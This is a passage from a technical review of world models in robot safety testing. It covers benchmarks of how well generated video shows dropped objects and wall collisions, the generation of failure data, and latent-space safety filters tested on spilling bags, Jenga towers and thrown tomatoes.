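Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between arm and object with their benchmark, *WorldOracle*. They recorded robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, then replayed the actions in seven world models and compared the generated video with the recordings. Because the actions are fixed in advance, no policy reacts to the generated frames, and any difference from the recordings comes from the world model.

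The training data here did include failures. The group adapted the models to the main robot, the AgiBot G2, using 1,779 recordings of about a minute each. Roughly 20% of the attempts in those recordings failed or went poorly, and about 40% of the attempts in the test recordings failed.

The group scored how closely the generated arm and object matched their true positions, from 0 to 100. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the object. IRASim, an older model, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model scored lower on the object than on the arm, on both robots and on human hands. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty, while the generated gripper comes up holding the fruit.

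Duan and colleagues also had a vision-language model check the result of each attempt, for instance whether the gripper held the fruit or whether water had spilled. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, passed 73% of these checks in the first 30 seconds and 60% over whole recordings of about two minutes. The other four models tested on the same robot passed 51% to 56% in the first 30 seconds and 33% to 42% over whole recordings. About 60% of the attempts succeeded, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding might pass roughly 60% of the checks. This comparison is loose because one attempt can have several checks, but it suggests that even 73% is a modest score.

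These scores do not separate failures shown as successes from successes shown as failures, so they give neither recall nor a false alarm rate. A check for spilled water records whether water spilled, but not how much.

Fruit picking was the weakest task for most models, while pouring water was among the better ones, which is surprising if one expects liquids to be difficult. Duan and colleagues suggest that a large cup is easier to locate than a small piece of fruit, which fits the small-region problem. This pattern is a problem for predicting damage, because a stem, a handle or the rim of a glass may cover only a few cells.

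### Making failures out of successes

A laboratory that needs more failures can let a policy run and keep its mistakes, or it can deliberately spoil a successful run. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches with their method CureWM. They copy the actions of a successful demonstration up to some moment and then change them, for example by loosening the grip, opening the gripper early, tilting the wrist or making the gripper slip while it carries the object. They apply each change at several strengths, run every altered sequence in simulation or on a robot, and label it by what happens, because a slightly loose grip often still holds the object.

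This produces pairs that start alike and end differently, so a model can no longer fit the data well while ignoring the actions.

Xu and colleagues compared a model trained on 140 altered failures with one trained on 140 fresh failures of a policy. Both models also trained on the same 580 altered runs that had succeeded. The models predict a score for how likely the task is to succeed. Successful actions scored higher than failing ones by 0.124 with the altered failures, 0.014 with the policy failures, and 0.003 with neither set of failures.

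Training on altered failures gave the better result, but the test favoured it, because all 484 failing sequences in the test were demonstrations altered in the same ways as the training data. A model trained on a policy's own mistakes might do better on a test made of such mistakes. The policy failures were also less varied, as 62% of those collected came from two of the ten tasks. All of them ended when time ran out, so it is unclear when the mistake happened. Xu and colleagues say the comparison does not show that policy failures are ineffective in general.

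Results from the longer-trained main model show which kinds of object motion it learned. They give the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would give 0.5.

| Change to the actions | Before CureWM | After CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Grip too loose | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Gripper opens too early | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Wrist tilts | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Slip while carrying | 0.68 | 0.70 |
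| Shaky contact | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hand overshoots | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Results improved a lot for loose grips and early releases but hardly at all for slips, though only 12 slips led to failure. Strong changes were also much easier than weak ones. For the strongest early releases, the figure rose from 0.36 (the released model's value) to 0.90, but for the weakest early releases that caused more than a few failures, it stayed at about 0.56. Xu and colleagues call the strength of a change its severity, meaning how far the command departs from the original, not how hard the object lands.

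At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model detected 70% of the 484 failures, up from 20%. Its false alarm rate on 1,196 successful sequences rose from 31% to 38%, and from 35% to 68% for tilted wrists alone. These rates concern task failure in general, and some failed tasks involve no drop.

The model also generated videos that looked like successes for some actions it had correctly scored as failures. In a set of 231 failures, the share scored as successes fell from 73% to 28% after training, but the share whose video looked more like a success than a failure fell only from 56% to 45%. With tilted wrists, 82% of the videos still looked more like successes after training, although the model now scored most of the same actions as failures. Someone watching the video to find out what happened to the object would often see the wrong outcome.

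The video was more accurate on a physical arm. Xu and colleagues started with the cup-moving model described earlier, a version of Ctrl-World. Human raters saw success in its videos for 8 of 15 sequences that had actually failed. After the model was trained further on 90 failed replays of the same task, the raters saw success in none of the 15. In one example, the earlier model shows the cup staying in the gripper, while the later one shows the release that actually occurred. Many laboratories could collect 90 such failures, at least with a cup that doesn't break when dropped. However, the improvement did not clearly carry over from the cup to a cube, so the model may need to be trained on failures with each new object.

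### After the object leaves the gripper

To predict a drop, a model has to show the object's fall as well as its release. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of world models and general video generators, partly on how objects fall, hit a surface, bounce and come to rest. None scored above 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Happy Horse, a commercial video generator, scored 92 for keeping an object's shape, size and colour consistent, but 12.7 for moving it according to simple physical rules. It could draw an undamaged mug very well and still get the fall wrong. That would make breakage harder to predict, because the speed of a fall is one of the few clues to damage that a video contains.

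*MiraBench* also reports results for the smaller DreamDojo model before and after training only on recordings of one humanoid robot's successes. The share of ordinary tasks completed in its videos rose from 14% to 92%, but its score for showing failures when the actions should cause them fell from 48.7 to 23.1. Training on successful demonstrations can therefore improve a world model on ordinary tasks while making it less likely to show a dropped object.

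General video generators have similar trouble with contact. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 of them an opening picture and a written instruction. All 13 scored lowest on contact and support. Typical errors were an object that rises although the gripper has closed on air, one that hovers, and one that falls too slowly. The three best models broke the contact rule in roughly one video in six or seven, and the support rule about as often. These rates are approximate because they come from a trained judge model that agreed with people only 70% of the time on contact and 66% on support. The instructions described ordinary tasks, with no robot commands and no intended accidents.

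Results on drops are more encouraging. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) fine-tuned a Cosmos model on recordings of a two-armed robot handling reels of electronic components. The recordings included missed pickups, slips and drops during the handover between the arms. They took the motion from a failed run, inserted it into the scene of a successful one, and had the model generate what followed. From 108 attempts they selected 75 clips that showed a failure, and 69 of those showed the intended kind. In one clip, a reel of a different colour from the original falls onto the table beside the bin.

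So a world model can show drops after seeing a fairly small number of them. Nobody ran the inserted motion on the real robot in the new scene to check whether the drops are correct, but the clips were still useful for training a failure detector. A detector trained with them caught 33 of 36 real failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained on real recordings alone. It also raised no false alarms in 41 clean runs, compared with five for the other detector.

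### When the video shows a different mistake

In a closed-loop test, an error about the object can change which accident occurs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot collecting laundry. In the reference run, it picks up a cloth and drops it. In the world model, the same policy tries to grasp the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, so their success rates would match. The difference is harmless with a cloth, but if the object were a plate, the first run would break something and the second may not.

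A model's videos can also show failures at the wrong stage of a task. In a simulated task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and at placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, it failed at grasping in 6% and at placing in 46%. A block that the robot never picks up stays on the table, but one that it lets go of during placement can fall. A tester who used these videos to decide where to put padding or when to slow the arm down would get the wrong answer.

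Small changes in a scene can decide whether a grasp holds, but the models understated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). This is partly because Zhang and colleagues picked pairs of scenes whose reference success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, and a large true difference leaves more room to guess too low than too high. But the models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best model identified the less reliable scene in 59% of pairs when an object had been turned and in 69% when it had been moved, compared with at least 95% for a repeat of the reference simulation.

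One of these pairs involves a bottle that the robot has to adjust. The policy succeeded in every reference run with the bottle turned to −60 degrees and failed in every run at −80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the extra turn would make success more likely, and a fifth predicted no change. The other two predicted that the success rate would fall by 20 percentage points, when it actually fell by 100.

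## Walking through walls: collisions in interactive video models

Interactive video models can let the viewer go through a wall, even though a wall should be easier for a world model than a bottle or a cup, since it stays still and the model only has to keep the viewer from going through it. In these models, a user steers a camera through a generated scene, much as in a video game, and the model generates the next second or so of video from the past frames and the user's command. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them. On one route, the camera in each model was commanded to move into a wall. Five cameras went through it and the sixth backed away.

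Engineers in computer graphics call the rule that those five broke non-penetration: two solid bodies cannot occupy the same space. A game engine enforces it with a map of every surface. It computes the gap $g$ between the moving body and the nearest surface and requires $g \ge 0$ along the whole path, since a fast body could otherwise jump through a thin wall between two frames. If a commanded movement $u$ points into a surface whose outward direction is $n$, the engine removes the part that points inwards:

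$$v = u - \min(0,\, u \cdot n)\, n$$

A body that meets a wall head-on stops, while one that takes a 90-centimetre step at 45 degrees to the wall slides about 64 centimetres along it.

An interactive video model has no such map or rule. Dai and colleagues suspect that its training videos rarely, if ever, show a wall blocking a command, which would make such commands out of distribution. That is plausible, because people who film or play games mostly walk around walls, but it is a conjecture, not based on a count of such cases in the six training sets.

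### Routes that all end in an obstacle

Older benchmarks give little evidence on collisions because their routes mostly avoid them. Dai and colleagues found that only 13 of the 158 navigation cases in WBench, one of these benchmarks, lead into a visible obstacle. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, found models passing through solid obstacles, but they routed their tests of steering and memory through open space so that collisions would not distort the scores. That is sensible for those tests, but it means that accidents are mostly missing, as they are from demonstration data.

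NoPeBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, sends the camera into an obstacle on each of its 100 routes. The routes run through 32 scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine, and end at 66 walls and 34 objects, such as statues and boulders. Each route begins with footage from the engine. Between half a second and three seconds before contact, the world model takes over and generates the next five seconds under the same command. The engine also carries out the command with collisions switched on, so the testers know what should happen. In the engine's version, the camera stops on 35 routes and slides along the obstacle on the other 65.

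To check a generated video, a program reconstructs the camera's path from the frames and lays it over the engine's map. It looks for three violations:

- **Penetration:** the camera enters solid geometry.
- **Tunnelling:** the camera jumps past the obstacle between frames, so no frame shows it inside.
- **Vanishing:** the obstacle disappears as the camera approaches, although the map still has it there.

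The program also flags a camera that touches the obstacle and then gets much further than the engine's camera. It correctly classified 366 of 391 engine videos with known outcomes, and 149 of 152 walk-throughs. It ignores shallow penetration because the reconstructed path can be off by 10 to 30 centimetres. That tolerance hardly matters for someone walking into a wall, but it would be far too coarse for a gripper next to a wine glass.

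### Most cameras go through

The table shows the percentage of the 100 routes that had a violation, for the unmodified models and for three attempts to prevent violations. The last column is NoPeWorld, the researchers' own method. It has two versions, and the table uses the one that works with all six models.

| World model | Unmodified | Text prompt | Depth estimator | NoPeWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
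| LingBot-World 2.0 | 89 | 94 | 2 | 7 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 86 | 83 | 0 | 15 |
| Echo-WM | 86 | 86 | 2 | 3 |
| Evoke-Turbo | 77 | 80 | 4 | 30 |
| WorldPlay2 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hy-Nomas | 95 | 95 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 74 | 75 | 10 | 16 |

WorldPlay2 looks much better than the rest, partly because its camera moved backwards against the command on 36% of routes. Moving backwards avoids the wall, but it is not what would have happened.

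Every route really ends in contact, so a safety tester would want a stricter count, in which a video predicts the collision only if the camera reaches the obstacle and then stops or slides. On average, about 15% of the unmodified videos show this, even counting those where the camera stops slightly short, so the models' recall for collisions is roughly 15%. False alarms were rare. On 50 control routes with nothing in the way, five of the models never stopped early, and WorldPlay2 did so on 4%. The benchmark does not measure severity, so hitting a wall at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at five metres per second in a car.

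For the text prompt, the researchers added a sentence to the scene description giving the obstacle's name, side and distance in metres, and saying that the camera should stop or slide. This was more help than a tester could normally give, because the distance came from the engine, but it made almost no difference. Five of the models take their motion from a planned camera path, and the added sentence hardly affected that motion. WorldPlay2, which takes keystrokes, improved a little.

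### Predicting the collision from internal features

All six models are diffusion transformers, which divide a video into patches and, at each layer, compute a long list of numbers for each patch, called its internal features. Dai and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained a small network, called a head, to predict from these features whether a movement would cause a collision. The head has fewer than two million parameters, while the models have at least 8.6 billion.

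The head worked well over short time spans. With LingBot-World 2.0, it rated a randomly chosen unsafe command as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one about 96% of the time for the segment of video about to be generated. For commands that would become unsafe one segment later, 0.75 seconds ahead, it did so about 83% of the time. Two segments ahead, the figure fell to between 64% and 67%, no better than a guess based only on how much of the clip had passed. To check that the head was not using later frames, the researchers replaced all the real frames after a certain moment with frames from another route. The head's decisions up to that moment did not change.

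So the features contain enough information to predict the collision, yet the model still generates a video in which the camera goes through the wall. Both can be true because a model must represent roughly where a wall is to make it grow larger as the camera approaches. The head combines that position with the commanded movement, and it learns from its training labels that a body has to stop there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the features describe where surfaces are, but much weaker evidence that they represent walls as solid.

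Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether the internal features of video generators distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. They recovered these features by running three generators backwards from videos of both kinds of event. With the best generator's features, a simple linear classifier told possible from impossible about 81% of the time. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance on the compressed video that the generator takes as input, so the researchers concluded that the generator constructs the distinguishing information itself.

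That conclusion may go too far. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) computed how much each region of the compressed video changed from one frame to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. From this, a linear classifier could pick the impossible video out of a pair about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy was 62% on the harder task of judging each clip alone, which is the task behind the 81% figure. The information was already in the input, but in a form that the simpler classifier could not use. Ghorbani also studied generators of human movement. Once he tuned the comparison fairly, their internal features added almost nothing about balance or flight to what their unfinished output already showed. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, and the features' advantage there faded as generation went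 on.

Ghorbani did not test NoPeWorld, but the same caution applies to it. When Dai and colleagues trained their head on pixels or compressed video instead of internal features, it chose movements hardly better than a program that always keeps the command. The frames must still show where the walls are, because a depth estimator working from them prevents more collisions on average than NoPeWorld does. That information is easier to find in the internal features because the model has already done most of the processing needed to extract it.

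### Replacing an unsafe movement

NoPeWorld uses the head as a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to damage, in this case a collision. To train the head, the researchers replayed 729 engine videos from 44 other scenes through the frozen model. At each decision, a program listed 34 possible movements: the command, a stop, several shorter steps, and turns of up to nearly 90 degrees to either side. The program swept a disc with a 25-centimetre radius along each movement on the engine's map and recorded the smallest gap. It also measured how far each movement was from the engine's own response, the stop or slide described above. The head learned to predict both measurements from the model's internal features.

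With $u$ as the command, $c$ as a candidate movement, $g(c)$ as its smallest gap and $\epsilon(c, u)$ as its distance from the engine's response, the ideal choice is

$$a^* = \arg\min_c \; \epsilon(c, u)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(c) \ge 5\ \text{cm}$$

A video model has no map from which to compute these quantities, so the head estimates them. The program discards every candidate whose estimated safety is too low and picks the remaining one closest to the engine's expected response. If none remains, the camera stops. A safe command usually runs unchanged.

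The filter can run at two points. In prediction mode, it uses features from the previous segment. On LingBot-World 2.0, this adds 0.7 seconds to a route that takes 53.7 seconds to generate. In collision mode, the model starts the first denoising step with the original command, and the filter reads the features and restarts that step if the command has to change. This adds 9.9 seconds.

Collision mode cut violations from 74% to 16% on average. The camera reached the obstacle and stopped or slid in 62% of videos, up from about 15%. On true footage, the head missed between 0.6% and 11.5% of unsafe commands, depending on the model, but it changed between 4% and 49% of safe ones. Most of those false alarms did little harm. On the open control routes, the cameras still covered 94% of the commanded distance on average, compared with 95% without the filter.

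Replacing unsafe commands with this kind of filter helps only if the model moves the camera as commanded, and Hy-Nomas often doesn't. Its head missed only 1.5% of unsafe commands, yet 40% of its generated videos still contained a violation. Even on open routes, 22% of its unmodified videos contained one.

The heads were trained only on first-person walks through static scenes, but they also helped in other scenes. Dai and colleagues ran the models from 131 other starting images and used vision-language models to check the videos for violations. Averaged over the six models, violations fell from about 44% to 19% with static obstacles and from 22% to 8% with moving ones, including people and vehicles.

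### Measuring depth from outside

The depth estimator in the table is a separate network that estimates the distance to each surface from the finished frames. If the command leads into a surface, the guard stops the camera. The guard had fewer violations than NoPeWorld's collision mode on four of the six models, so on these routes it is the better choice for only keeping the camera out of walls. It is slower, adding 14.7 seconds per route on LingBot-World 2.0, because the system must decode every segment and run a second network.

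The depth guard's other disadvantage is that it can only stop the motion, and it often does so too early. On the 35 routes where stopping is correct, the camera reached the obstacle in 27% of videos with the depth guard, compared with 51% under NoPeWorld. NoPeWorld can also steer the camera along a wall, though not very well. Its videos in collision mode reproduced only about 15% of the engine's sliding, against 4% for the depth guard.

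*Valerant* (Qiao, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses external geometry differently, to build game maps from a single picture. The system generates videos for five possible movements, reconstructs each scene as a cloud of points, and rejects any path on which a body-sized cylinder would hit too many points. Blank or reflective walls can leave few reliable points, so a second check rejects a path if the camera keeps moving forward while a nearby surface fills the view. The reconstruction also drifts over time, and the floor can rise until it registers as an obstacle in open space, so the system re-estimates the floor as the camera moves. *Valerant* illustrates the benefit with example scenes but gives no error rates.

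### A camera has no weight

A world model that prevents collisions instead of simulating them could hide a policy's failures during safety testing. Suppose a policy drives a robot's elbow towards a shelf of glasses inside a world model with a filter like NoPeWorld. The filter would replace the movement, the glasses would stay on the shelf, and the video would look like a safe run. A tester would have to log the filter's warnings and count each one as a predicted collision, because the video would not show the collision.

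Even a perfect count would not measure damage, because when a camera meets a wall in this benchmark, it stops and nothing else changes. A robot arm that hits a shelf can bend a joint or tip the shelf over. Dai and colleagues name contact that "pushes, carries, and shatters objects" as future work. Their 100 routes also leave out glass, thin poles and moving bodies, which are among the things a robot is most likely to break or hurt.

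The filter's safety margin would not suit a robot arm either. For the camera, any path that comes within five centimetres of a surface counts as unsafe, but a gripper under the same rule could never pick up a mug. A head for an arm, and the labels used to train it, would have to distinguish grasping an object from hitting it. A simulator could label each candidate movement with its contact force instead of its distance to the nearest surface. It is doubtful that a video model's features contain enough information to predict that force, because cameras do not measure weight.

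## The open bag of sweets: preventing spills inside a learned model

A safety filter for a robot arm has to allow contact and block only the movements that end in damage. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for an arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. The filter lets the arm grasp, drag and lift the bag in any way that keeps the sweets inside. It relies on a world model trained on recordings of the arm and the bag, because writing equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets would be extremely hard.

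### Training on real spills

The researchers made 1,300 recordings at 15 frames a second, with one camera on the arm's wrist and another facing the table. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random. In 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in the other 150 it spilled sweets on the table. At least one recording in nine contains a spill, a far higher share than in ordinary demonstration data.

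This world model predicts latent states, which the filter can use without turning them into video. DINOv2, a ready-made vision network, divides each camera image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, which together form the latent state. A second network learns to predict the next latent state from the last three and the arm's commands. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the states in the recordings, and uses no labels.

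The labels come in afterwards. For each recording with a spill, a person marked the moment when it became visible, and every later frame counted as a failure. This took the lead author about two and a half hours. A small classifier then learned a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which should be positive for a latent state $z$ in which nothing has spilled and negative once something has. Its training loss is

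$$\max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) \ \text{ for a safe frame}, \qquad \max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z)) \ \text{ for a failed one}$$

with $\delta$ a small positive number. A safe frame adds nothing to the loss once its margin exceeds $\delta$, and a failed frame adds nothing once its margin is below $-\delta$. Without $\delta$, the classifier could reach zero loss by giving every frame a margin of zero.

One spilled Skittle and an emptied bag get the same label, so the margin doesn't measure severity. Nothing in the training makes the filter choose a small spill over a large one.

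### Why a full bag can already be doomed

The classifier detects a spill only when sweets are already on the table. To prevent one, the filter has to know when a spill has become unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which no sequence of actions can avoid failure. It gives every state a value:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z'_a)\Big\}$$

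Here $z'_a$ is the next state the world model predicts if the arm takes action $a$. The first term, $\ell(z)$, is the present safety margin. The second is the best value the arm can reach with its next action. $V(z)$ is the smaller of the two. Because the same rule applies to every later state, $V(z)$ is the lowest margin along the best available future. If $V(z)$ is negative, every available future contains a spill.

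Suppose the arm holds the bag by its closed end and jerks it upwards. The numbers below are invented.

| Moment | Margin now | Best value still reachable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jerk, bag on the table | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Step 1: bag upside down, sweets sliding inside it | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Step 2: sweets at the opening | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Step 3: sweets on the table | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

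The calculation runs backwards from step 3, where the sweets stay on the table whatever the arm does, so the value is −0.6. At step 2 the arm can keep pulling, stop or lower the bag, but the sweets are already moving and all three actions lead to the spill. The value is therefore the lower of the classifier's 0.3 and the −0.6 from step 3, which is −0.6. At step 1 every action still leads to the spill, so the value is again −0.6, although nothing has left the bag and the classifier gives 0.7. Before the jerk, the arm can still leave the bag where it is, which leads to a state with a value of 0.8.

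Before every command, the world model predicts the next state. If that state's value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real arm), the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the action it rates as safest. The jerk in the example leads to a state with a value of −0.6, so the filter blocks it while the bag is still on the table.

Computing $V$ exactly is infeasible because the latent state contains tens of thousands of numbers, so two more networks approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning. One estimates the value and the other chooses the safest action. Both train only on states predicted by the world model, so this stage causes no more real spills. During training, the equation also includes a discount factor of 0.9999, which makes repeated updates settle on a single answer.

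Simulations suggest that the approximation can work. In one, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During a failed run, the learned value was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen. In another simulation, a car had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Compared with the exact solution, the learned value misclassified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as unsafe. The bag problem has no exact solution to compare with, so these error rates are unknown for spills.

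### Fifteen lifts with each policy

In the first tests on the real arm, a human operator controlled it. Without the filter, the operator could spill the contents by grabbing the bag by its closed end and pulling up sharply. The filter blocked this pull, slowed the arm when the operator swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. These were demonstrations, with no count of trials.

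To test the filter on a learned policy that would reliably spill, Nakamura and colleagues sealed the bag on the inside and recorded 100 demonstrations of an operator lifting it by the closed end. They trained a policy on these demonstrations and then tested it on an open bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter, a reduction of 64%. If the filter made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

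Unusually for work on world models, the researchers also measured the severity of each spill, as the percentage of sweets that fell out. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85% of the sweets. With it, three of the four spills were of a single Skittle, and the fourth was of 24% of the sweets. This is good evidence that the filter reduces damage, even though its labels do not distinguish small spills from large ones. Stopping a bad lift early probably keeps most of the sweets in the bag.

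In each of the four remaining spills, the filter may have missed the danger or intervened with an action that did not help, so the spill count does not measure how often it failed to recognise danger. A second policy, trained on careful lifts, was used to check whether the filter interfered needlessly. That policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, and still lifted the bag.

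The interference can be worse with other policies. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues show a run in which the original filter prevents the spill but also stops the policy from lifting the bag. The filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. They replaced this switch with a rule that considers only actions that preserve at least a set share of the value the safest action would preserve, and picks the one closest to the policy's own.

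A gradual correction needs a value that falls gradually as failure approaches. With a yes/no classifier, the margin jumps at the edge of failure, and all actions can look about equally safe until shortly before that point. The researchers therefore penalised steep changes in the margin during training, which needed no new labels. They also trained the value on both the task policy's actions and safe ones. On the real arm, the share of runs that completed the task without a spill rose from 38% to 80%. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also warns that latent filters can disrupt tasks, and regards them as valuable in practice but without strict guarantees.

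### Other bags and other rules

All the training recordings show a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. To test the filter in unfamiliar conditions, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. It prevented the spill with a green bag, with a purple bag, and with the red bag on a black cloth.

The filter did not stop the arm from lifting any of three kinds of M&M's bag, and the Classic and Peanut bags spilled. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. According to the paper, DINOv2 represents bags of different colours similarly, but the prediction network had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. The M&M's bags are stiffer and papery, and their contents weigh different amounts, which a camera cannot measure. This is only a handful of replays, but it is a reason to test filters on objects that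 behave differently as well as objects that look different.

The filter also protects against only one kind of failure, and a new rule requires a new value. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the rule with an image when the robot is already at work. The robot sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. The user shows it an image with chocolates in a forbidden place, and the filter keeps the latent state from becoming too similar to that image. The filter learns to do this by training with random images from the recordings as forbidden outcomes.

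Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden places on the real table. The chocolates came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. The user can make the filter more cautious without retraining it by changing its similarity threshold. But whatever the user forbids must resemble an image from the training recordings, so a user could not forbid a broken glass if no glass broke in those recordings.

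### Safe futures that the model invents

A world model can also predict a safe outcome for an action whose real outcome never appeared in its training data, and the filter then approves the action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and a forbidden zone that the car never entered in the training recordings. When the commands drive the car into the zone, the model predicts that it will suddenly appear in a safe place elsewhere.

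Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not catch this error, because a car in a safe place looks perfectly familiar. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the step from one state to the next is familiar. They train five or ten small networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. The networks should agree where the data are plentiful and disagree where there are none. With $p_k$ as the distribution predicted by network $k$, and $H$ as entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the disagreement is

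$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

If the outcome is random by nature, all the networks should predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each network makes a narrow prediction in a different place, $u$ is large. The new safety margin treats such a step as a failure:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u)\}$$

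Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is the largest disagreement allowed. The rest of the method stays the same, so the value equation now also finds states from which the robot cannot avoid entering unfamiliar ones.

The researchers set the threshold $\epsilon$ using held-out recordings. In their experiment with a real Jenga tower, they chose it so that a new recording of the same kind has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar steps for unfamiliar ones, but not how many dangers it misses.

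After training only on safe drives of the simulated car, the new filter detected 95% of unsafe states and gave false alarms for 7% of safe ones. In a second test, the researchers trained both filters on 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, a few of which hit an obstacle. The original filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and the new one classified 5% as safe.

That advantage disappeared when the data included more examples of collisions. With 500 random drives in the data, both filters had a balanced accuracy of 97%. For a hazard that a laboratory can stage easily, such as spilled sweets, collecting more accidents may therefore work as well as measuring disagreement. Researchers can also try to steer generated video towards a spill.

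Seo and colleagues then simulated an arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original type | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty-aware | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained only on successes had to treat every kind of failure as unfamiliar, and it was barely better than the original type of filter. Including failures in the training data therefore helped, even though the method is designed to handle failures missing from that data. With a different task policy, the original type of filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. The new filter cut it to 15% but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

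The training data for the real Jenga tower consisted of 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. The researchers replayed 50 movements that had each brought the tower down. It still collapsed in 82% of the runs with the original type of filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware filter. This is the uncertainty-aware filter's strongest result, but the test used only movements that had caused collapses, so it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks safe ones.

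When even the safest action would lead to an unfamiliar situation, the robot halts and waits for a person. In the Jenga experiment, it kept working when the target block had a new colour but halted when the images were very different from the training data. Halting is sensible with a tower of wooden blocks, but an arm that halts while holding a tilted bag may still spill the contents.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

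Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar. Several networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which keeps their disagreement low. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that reaches a slippery patch and moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement hardly changes, and the car hits an obstacle.

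Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, raised another objection to the uncertainty-aware filter. A filter that avoids every unfamiliar place can be needlessly strict, because some of those places may be safe. Their filter compares the safety value it predicted with the one it computes a step later, and raises its threshold when the prediction was too optimistic. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold. However, it failed on Cao and Bansal's slippery patch. Both values come from a network trained on the same wrong world model, so they can match even while the car is heading for the obstacle.

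Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the world model with the cameras. At each step it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one computed from the new images. It then assumes that the next prediction could be off by a similar distance $r$, and uses the worst value within that distance:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le r} V(z)$$

The distance $r$ adjusts during the run. The filter aims for errors larger than $r$ in 20% of steps. It sets $r$ so that a given percentage of past errors are larger than $r$, starting from 20%. After each error larger than $r$, it lowers this percentage by 4 points, which increases $r$. After any other step, it raises the percentage by 1 point. At the start, when there are few past errors, $r$ takes the largest value allowed. On the slippery patch, the measured error rises at once, $r$ grows, and the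 filter steers the car away in time.

In the test on a real arm, the robot threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A throw counted as a failure if the tomato landed outside the bin. Cao and Bansal did not measure how hard it landed or whether it burst. The training data contained 350 successful throws and 150 failed ones. For the test, they replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

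Under familiar conditions every filter saved many of the throws that would have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original type of filter and the one by Huriot and colleagues saved few, while the other two saved many. In the third condition, the camera images arrived ten frames (two thirds of a second) late, and Cao and Bansal's filter saved twice as many throws as the next best.

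As Cao and Bansal say, the filter's weakness is that it becomes more careful only after a prediction has gone wrong. A car on a slippery patch produces several prediction errors before it reaches the obstacle, but when a glass slips out of a gripper, the first and only error may come when the glass is already falling.

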